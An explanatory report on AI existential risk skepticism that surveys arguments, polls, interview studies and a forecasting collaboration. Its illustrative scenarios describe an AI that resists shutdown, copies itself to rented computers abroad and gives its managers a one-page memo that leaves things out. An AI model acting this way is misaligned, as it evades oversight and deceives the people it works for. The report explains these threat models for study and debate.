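# How to talk one-on-one with people who doubt AI risk

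## What exactly does a skeptic of AI risk doubt?

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. Many people also use the phrase for smaller harms, such as fraud or lost jobs, but here it has the narrow meaning unless the text names another risk. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of the ways AI could harm whole societies, traces the worry to fiction, beginning with Samuel Butler in 1863, and then to scientists. Alan Turing warned of it in 1951. Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 about the difficulty of ensuring that the purpose people put into a machine is the one they really want, and in 1966 I. J. Good warned about machines that rapidly improve themselves.

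Experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, who thinks it is effectively zero. LeCun is a skeptic, meaning here someone who thinks AI risk is very unlikely, very distant or badly argued. Yampolskiy is a concerned person, meaning someone who gives it a substantial probability this century. Many skeptics worry about other harms from AI. A listener learns little about what someone thinks from the label "skeptic", because the argument for AI risk has several parts, and a person can reject only one of them and still reach an estimate close to LeCun's.

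### The argument in four steps

The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* puts the case in two sentences without jargon: many experts believe that we will soon create AIs far smarter and more powerful than humans, and there is a good chance that we won't be able to control what they do. That is short enough for a dinner table. But the second sentence packs several claims together, and a skeptic may well accept some of them. Spread out, the argument runs like this:

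1. People build very capable AI.
2. That AI can turn its ability into power over events.
3. Its goals conflict with ours.
4. People fail to notice or stop it in time.

Suppose a supermarket chain puts an AI in charge of its buying, pricing and contracts, and tells it to maximize profit over the next ten years.

Step one concerns whether a machine could do that whole job. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do about every mental task a capable person can. A superintelligence would be far better than the best people at nearly all of these tasks. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them and are on track to automate most AI research within a few years. Years of progress could then come in months, though the paper stresses how uncertain this is.

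Settling definitions early in a conversation helps, because small changes in wording change the answers a lot. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers a survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098.

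Suppose the supermarket's AI exists, bargains better than any supplier's staff, and can sign contracts, move money and rent more computers when it needs them. Its abilities then give it power. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) predicts that people will willingly hand over much of this power, because a firm that keeps slow human managers in charge loses business to one that doesn't. It adds that software, unlike a human brain, can be copied perfectly at no cost. A skeptic can answer that intelligence doesn't automatically bring authority. Many brilliant people never run anything, and humans who can say no still control the warehouses, the banks and the police.

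Step three depends on alignment, which means making an AI's goals and conduct match what its makers and users intend. The chain's owners wanted profit within the law and within reason, but they wrote only "profit". An AI that follows that instruction to the letter earns nothing if its managers switch it off and less if they cap its spending, so it has a reason to prevent both, even without a grudge against them. An AI with the goal of curing malaria would also have reason to prevent both. This is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give a capable agent the same reasons to seek resources and avoid shutdown. Growiec and Prettner list four such intermediate goals for an AI: surviving with its aims intact, gaining resources, becoming more efficient, and improving its knowledge and technology.

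*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage in which Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called a hostile AI less probable than one that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes us out in pursuit of something else. Skeptics reply that a program is a tool with no drives, or that engineers can train it to want what we want.

By step four the supermarket's managers should be worried, but the quarterly reports are excellent, so they aren't. Meanwhile the AI has put copies of itself on rented computers abroad, so the off switch at head office stops only one of them. Growiec and Prettner argue that there is no room for trial and error here, because people can't correct an AI once it has taken control, so they have to get alignment right beforehand. The natural reply is that we would see smaller failures first and learn from them, as we did with aircraft. Nobody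 has died in this story, either. For it to become AI risk in the full sense, the same thing would have to happen with systems so powerful and widespread that no court, army or rival AI could undo it, and a listener can reasonably ask how that would happen.

### Putting numbers on the steps

Say that Anna, a concerned person, gives the four steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. The numbers are made up. Each one assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, so her 0.5 for step two is the chance that very capable AI gains power over events *if* people build it. To get the chance of all four together she multiplies:

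0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.09, or 9%

Her friend Ben agrees with her about steps one, three and four. He just doesn't see how a computer program gets hold of the world, and he gives step two 0.01:

0.9 × 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.0018, or 0.18%

Anna and Ben agree on three of the four steps, but their totals differ by a factor of fifty. If Anna spends the evening on step three and shows Ben enough cases of AI systems disobeying instructions that he doubles his figure from 0.4 to 0.8, his total rises only to 0.36%, and he is still a skeptic. She also couldn't have told from his total which step he doubted. If he had doubted step four instead and given it 0.01, his total would have been the same 0.18%. So the first task in such a conversation is to find out which step the person doubts.

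The product has serious gaps as an estimate of the real risk. It follows one route to disaster, and there may be several. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could kill everyone into five pathways, according to who, if anyone, intends it. States, other institutions, individuals or the AI itself intend it in the first four, and nobody does in the fifth. Humanity has to block all five. If each had an independent 2% chance, the chance of at least one would be 9.6%, so a skeptic who shows that one story is far-fetched still has to address the others. Concerned people should not rely on this argument too heavily, though. Each route needs its own evidence, and somebody who moves to the next disaster whenever a listener finds a flaw in the last one is not going to convince anybody.

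The first step may not be necessary. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could threaten human survival without reaching human level, let alone superintelligence.

Multiplying the steps also gives the wrong answer when one fact affects several of them. Suppose Ben thinks two futures are equally likely. In one, AI becomes vastly smarter than people, and steps two and four each have a probability of 0.9. In the other, AI levels off near human ability, and each step has a probability of 0.1. His average for each step is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 0.25. But the probability of both steps together is 0.81 in the first future and 0.01 in the second, which averages to 0.41. Multiplying is therefore a poor way to calculate the risk, though it is still good for finding where two people disagree.

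### The kinds of skeptic

Some people, including experts, have never heard the argument for AI risk or know only the film version with angry robots. Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning, and 63% of them had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. (The survey's abstract says only 21% had heard of it, which is inconsistent with that figure.) The least concerned people were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field concludes that communication should begin with the basic concepts. But low concern could just as well be the cause of low familiarity, since people who find the worry silly have little reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a single AI safety fellowship, where these terms are in everyday use.

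Others know the argument but think it concerns a distant future. They doubt step one, or only how soon it will happen.

A person who accepts the idea of very capable AI but sees no danger in it rejects one of the later steps. Field found two clusters of beliefs, one in which AI is a controllable tool and one in which it is an uncontrollable agent. People who thought that future AIs will have no goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn them off and that warnings of catastrophe go too far. These are separate claims, so the correlation between them suggests an underlying worldview, meaning a person's general expectations about how the world works, such as how fast it changes or how far to trust long arguments. But the clusters are loose, since Field counted correlations as weak as 0.25, so many people must hold beliefs from both.

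Other people may accept all four steps. Some of them think present harms matter more and want attention on fraud, surveillance or lost jobs. The dispute with them is about priorities, so raising their estimate of the risk from 1% to 9% may not settle it. Others think nobody can do anything about the risk, because companies and governments will race ahead regardless. They don't doubt the risk itself and may put it higher than Anna does, so more argument for the four steps will only make them gloomier.

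Some people decline to estimate the risk at all. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports on a Swedish newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers put the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050 at 60–80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and another group thought we know far too little to make any estimate.

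### Objections, beliefs and cruxes

People rarely say which kind of skeptic they are. Suppose a man tells a car dealer that electric cars are too expensive. The dealer finds him one that costs less than a petrol car, and he still doesn't buy it. Price was his surface objection, the first reason a person gives for doubt, whether or not the doubt depends on it. He drives 300 kilometres to his mother's house every Christmas and expects an electric car to strand him in the cold. That expectation is his underlying belief, the one that, stated or not, would change his conclusion if it changed. The crux is the question whose answer would change his mind, here whether this car can cover 300 kilometres in freezing weather. Once he and the dealer have identified that question, they can look up the answer.

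Skeptics of AI risk sometimes mean exactly what they say, and looking for hidden motives in everyone will insult those who do. But the same sentence can express quite different beliefs. "It's just autocomplete" might mean that AI will never be very capable, that it will be capable but unable to act in the world, or that it can't want anything.

### How common is doubt?

Only a minority of the public dismisses AI risk outright. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll from the end of September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 25% were not. In a mid-September Politico poll, covered in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), Americans chose from descriptions of the risk: 17% said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate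 one. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that across the six countries in the same poll, between 22% and 33% of people saw a very low risk or none. Both polls came during a run of alarming news about AI, so they may show more concern than usual.

Concern like this can be shallow. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 American voters in May and June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Voters may be resigned to the danger, or it may feel too remote to vote on. The other 73% are not all skeptics, since Anna, at 9%, would not call extinction likely either. Many people also have a different danger in mind. Quinnipiac University found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting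 on their own.

The best figures on researchers' views come from the AI Impacts survey, which collected 1,580 usable answers in December 2024. Portfolio gives a median of 10% for human extinction or a similarly severe and lasting loss of power, up from 5% a year earlier, and 51% of researchers said at least 10%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the lower quartile as 1%, so about a quarter of these researchers are skeptics by most standards. Only one in ten of those invited replied, and the survey probably has too few people from the leading AI companies.

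The view that AGI is impossible is now rare. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) covers an October survey of 103 researchers in which 3.9% thought AGI was impossible and 22.3% thought it already existed. Doubts about timing and danger were much more common in Field's earlier sample, where 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, 37% that future AIs will be tools without goals, and 35% that we can always turn them off.

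Putting other harms first is even more common. Portfolio reports that in the AI Impacts survey, 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI that makes false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Experts can expect serious harm without expecting extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, but a loss of 100 billion dollars was enough to count as catastrophic.

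Some researchers think warnings of AI catastrophe are overblown but still think the risk deserves concern. Of the people Field surveyed, 43% agreed that warnings of catastrophic risk are generally overblown, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

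## What objections do skeptics give when they are asked?

Interviews let skeptics explain their objections in their own words, whereas surveys measure how many people agree with statements someone else wrote. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers by video call in February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Field later drew the nine belief statements in the survey described above from 42 of these interviews, so a statement such as "we can always turn them off" began as an objection that researchers raised with Gates.

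### What Gates asked

According to *Interviews*, the project's overview page, Gates picked 92 of the 97 interviewees at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. The other five were recommended. Most of the 97 were men, most worked in academia, and 38 were still doing a PhD. In the talk *Risks from Advanced AI*, Gates (2022) explained that the invitation didn't mention risk, to avoid biasing the sample. The sample may still be biased, because the people invited chose whether to answer.

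Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates first asked people what excited and worried them most about AI, and then what the world would look like in 50 years or more, which most had never thought about. Gates then described AGI, an AI that could do any human job, including a scientist's or a chief executive's, recalled how far the field had come since 2012, and asked whether such a system would ever exist and, if so, when.

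Gates waited until then to present two arguments for danger, using an example similar to the supermarket AI. Someone tells an AI acting as chief executive to maximize profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Engineers struggle to turn wishes like these into mathematics, so the AI may pursue something slightly different. Gates asked people what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

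In the second example, the same AI notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. It needs their approval and they want a one-page memo, so it gives them one that leaves things out. Gates asked about the argument that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off or limiting them, which is an instance of instrumental convergence.

Gates often argued back during the interviews, so some people may have conceded a point out of politeness. Other interviews ran out of time before the off switch came up.

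### How many accepted the arguments?

*Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that the researchers were "pretty split" on both arguments. For each argument, 55 of the 97 said at some point that it was valid. An assistant labeled the answers in most of the transcripts, with help and corrections from Gates.

That apparent narrow majority for the concerned side depends on counting anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it, whatever else they said. If anyone who ever called an argument invalid is instead counted as rejecting it, then 61% of those who answered (58 people) reject the alignment argument and 56% (51 people) reject the off-switch argument. At least 18 people must have called the alignment argument both valid and invalid in the same conversation.

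The labels are rough. The taggers didn't work blind, and nobody checked every label. Gates said in the 2022 talk that researchers seemed much less willing to accept the off-switch argument than the alignment one, but the counts show no sign of this.

### What the researchers objected to

Thirty people said at some point that AGI will never happen, though nine of them also gave a date for it. Their most common reason was that they couldn't see current progress leading to it. Others told Gates that there is something special about human biology or creativity, that an AI would need a body and perhaps a childhood among people, or that we would have to understand the brain first. Some found it strange to think that humans could make something smarter than themselves. Some expected that people would notice and stop if AGI started to look dangerous.

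Skeptics commonly answered the alignment argument by saying that researchers will solve the problem in the normal course of their work, since a product that doesn't do what its makers want is a bad product. Others expected engineers to catch the faults by testing systems before release, or to avoid giving an AI such a crude goal in the first place. Some pointed out that humans have alignment problems too, or that perfect alignment isn't necessary. This objection is better than it may sound, because most companies survive even though their employees' goals only roughly match the owners'.

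The most common reply to the off-switch argument was that engineers would not choose a loss function, the number that training is designed to minimize, that rewards an AI for resisting shutdown. The next most common was that people or other AIs would oversee the AI. A few skeptics thought we could simply not tell the AI that it can be shut down.

Seventeen people said misuse was the bigger problem, and eleven said AI was less dangerous than other large threats. Researchers mentioned Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began during the interview period. These figures count only people who raised the point themselves, so more may have agreed. Shermohammed and Gates report that many also assumed "other people are on top of this", meaning governments, AI companies or society at large.

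People's views of the alignment argument seem to have depended on their field. In computer vision, 57% never called the argument valid, compared with 18% in safety and related fields such as privacy. But each group had fewer than 20 people, and people who already find the argument plausible may choose to work on safety.

### Skeptics who already knew the argument

For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, Trötzmüller (2022) interviewed 22 people from effective altruism, a movement whose members look for the ways of giving and working that do the most good. AI risk was already one of the movement's main causes. Half of the interviewees had spent 10 to 50 hours on AI safety, and another 40% had spent at least 100.

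Trötzmüller advertised in the movement's online groups for people who thought the worry about AI was overblown. He accepted only those who thought AGI could not plausibly cause human extinction or that the movement overrated the importance of AI safety, so someone could accept the danger and still qualify. He wanted to cover every argument and deliberately didn't count how often each came up.

Many of the interviewees' objections would have been familiar to Gates, such as that we don't understand the brain, that people will always supervise AI, and that we can switch it off. But some interviewees had developed these ideas further. One argued that current AI learns statistical patterns, which are necessary for intelligence but not sufficient. Nobody knows what else is needed, the interviewee said, so progress in learning patterns isn't evidence that we are getting closer to finding it. On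 this view, worrying today is much like worrying when the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess.

They also raised many objections about power, the second step of the argument. One compared the world to the weather, which even good models can't predict far ahead, and concluded that extra intelligence would give an AI little influence. Another said that humans are powerful because millions of them have organized themselves over 10,000 years, and that a single superintelligence would face that organized society alone. Others raised practical obstacles, saying that an AI would need money, chips and electricity, and that to get them it would have to fool banks, investors and hired helpers without anyone noticing.

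The interviewee with the most technical objection accepted that an AI could make plans with many steps, but denied that avoiding shutdown could be one of those steps in anything like current machine learning. The argument was that if engineers discard interrupted training runs instead of scoring them as failures, the AI is never penalized for being shut down, so it has no way to learn that shutdown is bad.

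Other objections were about the people making the argument. Interviewees said that the community looked like a cult around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, that most of its ideas went back to a few respected thinkers, and that working on the world's most important problem brings status. One compared AI safety workers to medical students who think they have the diseases they are studying. Another was suspicious of researchers who ask a charitable movement to pay their salaries.

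Interviewees also wanted better evidence to justify spending on AI safety. One noted that AI safety had become a close second to global health in grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds both, and said this required a proportionate justification. Some asked for examples of AI that had already gone wrong, or for technical detail instead of analogies and short stories. Another asked why, if the danger is so great, nobody was talking about a total ban on AI development.

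One person listed what they would have to believe before taking the threat seriously: that there is a point of no return, that we can't detect it until we have passed it, that we haven't passed it yet, that acting now would make us less likely to pass it, and that we can work out what action to take. They didn't believe all five. Someone can accept all four steps of the argument for AI risk and still reject the last two of these beliefs.

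People new to the argument mostly disputed whether such a machine could exist and whether engineers would be so careless. The effective altruists disputed those things too, but they had also had time to form views about the community, its evidence and its budget. Part of the contrast comes from the questions, since Trötzmüller asked whether the movement overrated AI safety and Gates didn't. Even with this longer exposure to the argument, the effective altruists' objections varied in quality. Trötzmüller thought some were well reasoned, while others had convincing refutations that the person had never come across. In Gates's view, the five recommended researchers had thought unusually hard about alignment, and the wider sample's arguments were generally less careful (*Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, 2022).

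### What lawmakers said

Politicians are also mostly new to the argument, but they know much less about the technology than Gates's researchers do. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes meetings with more than 70 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. She works for ControlAI, which campaigns for regulation of the most advanced AI. She estimates that 80–85% of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

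García Martínez usually opened with a statement, signed by AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies, that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Some lawmakers answered that company heads were exaggerating the power of their product to attract investment. She considers this a fair concern. Her opening also invites it, because when a case rests on who signed a statement, listeners have good reason to ask what the signatories gain from it.

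Others were defeatist, and asked how we could manage something this powerful if we can't even get videos of suicides off the internet. One parliamentarian said that a company's board would stop it from building something unacceptably dangerous. Some people assumed that an AI would have to be conscious or evil to scheme, meaning to work secretly toward goals its makers don't want. When consciousness came up with Gates's researchers too, Gates tried to steer them away from it, thinking that the danger doesn't depend on it.

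This is a campaigner's account, without transcripts or counts of objections. García Martínez also warns that parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that an idea is stupid, so the harshest objections are probably missing from it.

### The objections side by side

The numbers in the last column refer to the four steps set out earlier: capable AI (1), power (2), conflicting goals (3) and failure to stop it (4).

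| Objection in plain words | Who gives it | Step it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| I can't see today's AI ever getting that far | AI researchers, effective altruists | 1 |
| Machines lack something that brains have | AI researchers, effective altruists | 1 |
| People have predicted this for decades and been wrong | Effective altruists | 1 (timing) |
| The chatbot I tried wasn't much good | UK lawmakers and their staff | 1 |
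| Being clever doesn't make you powerful | Effective altruists | 2 |
| It has no body, and it would need our money, chips and electricity | Effective altruists | 2 |
| Nobody would design it to want that | AI researchers, effective altruists | 3 |
| It would have to be conscious or evil | UK lawmakers | 3 |
| It will learn our morals from us | Effective altruists | 3 |
| People's goals conflict too, and we cope | AI researchers | 3 (how much it matters) |
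| We would test it, supervise it and switch it off | AI researchers, effective altruists | 4 |
| Somebody responsible will prevent it | AI researchers, effective altruists, UK lawmakers | 4 |
| Other problems matter more | AI researchers, effective altruists | None (priorities) |
| The people warning us have something to gain | Effective altruists, UK lawmakers | None (trust) |
| Show me evidence instead of stories | Effective altruists | Any of the four |
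| We can't control technology anyway | UK lawmakers | None (whether action helps) |

Some objections can fit more than one row. "We would switch it off" is an objection to step four if the speaker is relying on alert humans, and to step three if the speaker thinks the machine wouldn't resist.

Other people may also doubt step two, even though only the effective altruists appear beside it. Gates asked about AGI, alignment and shutdown, but not about how an AI would get power. A researcher who doubted that step, as Ben did in the earlier example, might have had no reason to mention it.

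The table also doesn't show how common each objection is among skeptics in general. None of the three groups is a sample of the public, and people who find the whole subject ridiculous are probably the least likely to give up an hour to discuss it. The choice of sample can make a large difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, the audience's median estimate of AI risk was in the 40–60% range. AI researchers who were asked nearly the same question in a 2023 survey gave a median estimate of 5%.

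### What has changed since ChatGPT?

Researchers are now much less likely to say that AGI is impossible. In 2022, 22% of Gates's interviewees thought humanity would never develop it. In the October 2026 survey mentioned earlier, 3.9% of researchers thought it impossible. The two groups answered different questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a drop seems likely. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees, who works in medicine, said that a computer would never come up with a reasonable forecast of when AGI will arrive, because it wouldn't grasp that the question draws on many fields. Chatbots now discuss this point. A skeptic can still say that a chatbot's forecast is bad or involves no understanding, but can no longer easily claim that a machine can't attempt one.

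Doubts about AI improving itself have shifted from whether it can happen to how fast it would happen. Several of Trötzmüller's interviewees found the idea implausible, and one said that AI gets better at what we train it for but never takes over and improves itself at everything else. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI at an accelerating rate, as the natural result of automating AI research. They disagreed about when it would start and how fast it would go, and academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies.

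Twenty of the 25 participants also named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. The study recruited many of them through papers and workshops on AI that improves itself or helps with research, so researchers who think the topic is nonsense were unlikely to be included.

Trust in the off switch and doubts about timing have lasted, judging by the answers to Field's later survey.

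The suspicion that company heads are hyping their product is newer, at least in that form. Trötzmüller's interviewees suspected researchers and charities of self-interest, while the lawmakers in 2025 suspected the companies. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, makes a broader version of the charge, arguing that the schools of thought behind long-term AI worries get outsized resources because they fit Silicon Valley's ambitions and politics. It also accuses them of technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course whatever people decide. If AGI is bound to come, people can only discuss how to survive it, and nobody asks whether these companies should be building it at all. The defeatist lawmakers made the same assumption, though they were among the skeptics.

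But some people in the industry play down the danger. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, who called many predictions about AI speculative and said its current problems deserve our full attention. Meta also builds advanced AI, so a skeptic who discounts warnings from company heads because of their financial interests should discount Clegg's reassurance for the same reason.

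## What deeper beliefs separate skeptics from concerned people?

The objections in the table may be unrelated, or they may come from a few general expectations that skeptics hold and concerned people don't. To find out, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, had 11 skeptics and 11 concerned people argue for eight weeks in April and May 2023. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (March 2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration, meaning that people who disagree learn to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would move them. A version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

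### Eight weeks of argument

The project followed a forecasting tournament that the institute ran in 2022. AI experts in the tournament gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events (usually months ahead, not decades), gave 0.38%. The two groups discussed the question for months and had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

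Some readers blamed the participants. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many of them had never really encountered the arguments for AI risk, perhaps including the "AI experts", who might only work on things like robot arms. So the institute tried again with more carefully chosen participants. The skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had argued well for that estimate. To find concerned people, the institute began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

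The skeptics read a series of essays on why AI could make this the most important century in history, and most of them put questions to AI risk experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Both groups debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, where they had to summarize each other's views and look for cruxes. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned person 31.

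By the end, the skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%.

Even that small drop had little to do with the skeptics. Six concerned people lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take notice after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that sounds like something learned in a debate, which was a better grasp of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typo.

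This kind of stubbornness also appears in debates outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars from many adversarial collaborations whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of catastrophe may have widened the gap. It covered human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars for at least a million years. A future in which AI permanently rules over eight billion healthy people would not count, although this report treats it as an AI risk. One reader of the institute's summary thought an extremely bad outcome of some kind was perhaps five times as likely as extinction, and found the focus on extinction misleading. But the groups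 also differed widely on whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity, so their disagreement was not only about whether a few people would survive.

### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. The simplest was that the groups hadn't engaged enough or didn't understand each other's arguments. After the project, they asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, then compared the skeptics' arguments for their own view with those the concerned people gave for it.

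Skeptics said that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everybody is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. They also expected people to solve alignment and control. The concerned group's list of the skeptics' reasons was much the same, but it had no separate entries for two of them: that there is too little evidence that AIs will want to harm large numbers of people, and that 2100 is too soon. The omission of timing matters because timing turned out to be one of the biggest differences between the groups.

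The skeptics correctly reported that the concerned group feared fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, instrumental convergence and reckless competition between companies. They also argued that a danger this large calls for caution even if it is unlikely, an argument the concerned people rarely used. One skeptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. Skeptics who think this way can agree with concerned people about what governments should do while remaining skeptical.

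Rosenberg and colleagues call all this moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main problem. "Moderate" seems right, because some participants complained that the other side had misread them or had its facts wrong. Also, plenty of people can summarize a religion they don't believe in without understanding why it moves those who do.

### Would events by 2030 settle it?

Perhaps the groups disagreed only because they expected different things from the next few years. If so, they should largely agree once they know how those years turn out. Staff and participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the institute collected quick forecasts on 33 questions.

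The best shared crux was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could do things such as copy itself without help and avoid shutdown. A yes would worry the skeptics, who wanted demonstrations more than theory, while a no would reassure the concerned people, because AI would have progressed for years without the danger appearing. Yet on average the answer would narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned person only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Popular topics of debate, such as AI's near-term effects on the economy and progress in many AI abilities, were weaker cruxes.

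The two groups' most informative questions also differed. The concerned people's were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the skeptics' were about new lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. A breakthrough in alignment research might therefore reassure a concerned person without changing a skeptic's view.

The small effect also has some ordinary explanations. People can't learn very much from seven years of news about the seventy years that follow. It would also be inconsistent for someone who puts the risk at 0.1% to expect a large change in their estimate, because if they thought they would probably soon put it at 5%, their estimate should already be higher. Finally, the institute may have missed the best questions.

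Rosenberg and colleagues add that people may read the same result differently. If an AI is reported to have resisted being shut down, a concerned person may picture a machine defying a powerful government, while a skeptic may picture a laboratory test in which something met the definition on a technicality. Each revises their beliefs to fit the event they imagined, so they may disagree as much as before.

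One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk. This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that when people whose reasoning they trust change their minds, people take it as a sign of surprising new information.

### A disagreement about when

Beyond 2030, the forecasts show agreement in places where an outsider might not expect it. These are the group medians from Rosenberg and colleagues:

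| Forecast | Skeptics | Concerned people |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (final estimate) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| By 2100, AI outdoes human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force deciding the future | Year 2450 | Year 2045 |
| At least one very bad outcome from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

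These skeptics expected very capable AI within the century, and then about 350 more years before it took over from people. Some explained that an AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still require humans.

The two groups' forecasts look closer in the last row, which shows that the concerned people placed most of the danger before 2100 while the skeptics spread it over a millennium. But the question for that row both allowed far more time and counted outcomes well short of extinction, such as the loss of half the population or a drop in average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. We can't tell from the answers how much each change contributed. Participants on both sides also stressed how little they trusted their own forecasts that far ahead.

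The year 2450 is also a rough figure because participants who expected the same future could give very different dates, depending on what they counted as AI displacing humans. The same reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether it counts if people defer to AI advisers that faithfully serve them, or if people gradually turn themselves into machines.

Besides timing, Rosenberg and colleagues name three long-run disagreements between skeptics and concerned people: how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone will stay difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond to the danger.

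### What counts as the normal course of events?

Their fourth explanation was that the groups differ about how the world works in general, and that the dispute about AI follows from this.

The skeptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. People have lived through plagues, wars and many new machines, and human extinction within one lifetime would be unlike anything in that history, so in their view anyone who predicts it needs very strong evidence. The concerned group started from what happens when a more intelligent species appears. Large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, and this group expected our own prospects to be poor once AI is much more capable than we are, unless something unusual saves us.

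Concerned people were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. Skeptics doubted that such arguments are useful for forecasting, and one compared the concerned group's scenarios to Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when their clocks reached the year 2000. This doubt is reasonable, because any step can be wrong, the key words ("intelligence", "goal") are vague, and clever people's reasoning has led them to predict many disasters that never happened. But Y2K is a poor example. Programmers spent years repairing the code beforehand, so the lack of major failures doesn't prove that the warnings were unfounded.

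Concerned people can reply that past frequencies are a poor guide to something unprecedented, and that someone has to choose which past cases to count. AI could be grouped with new technologies, nearly all of which people survived, or with new dominant species, which were bad for the previously dominant ones. One concerned participant concluded that this choice should at least make everyone less confident in their starting estimates.

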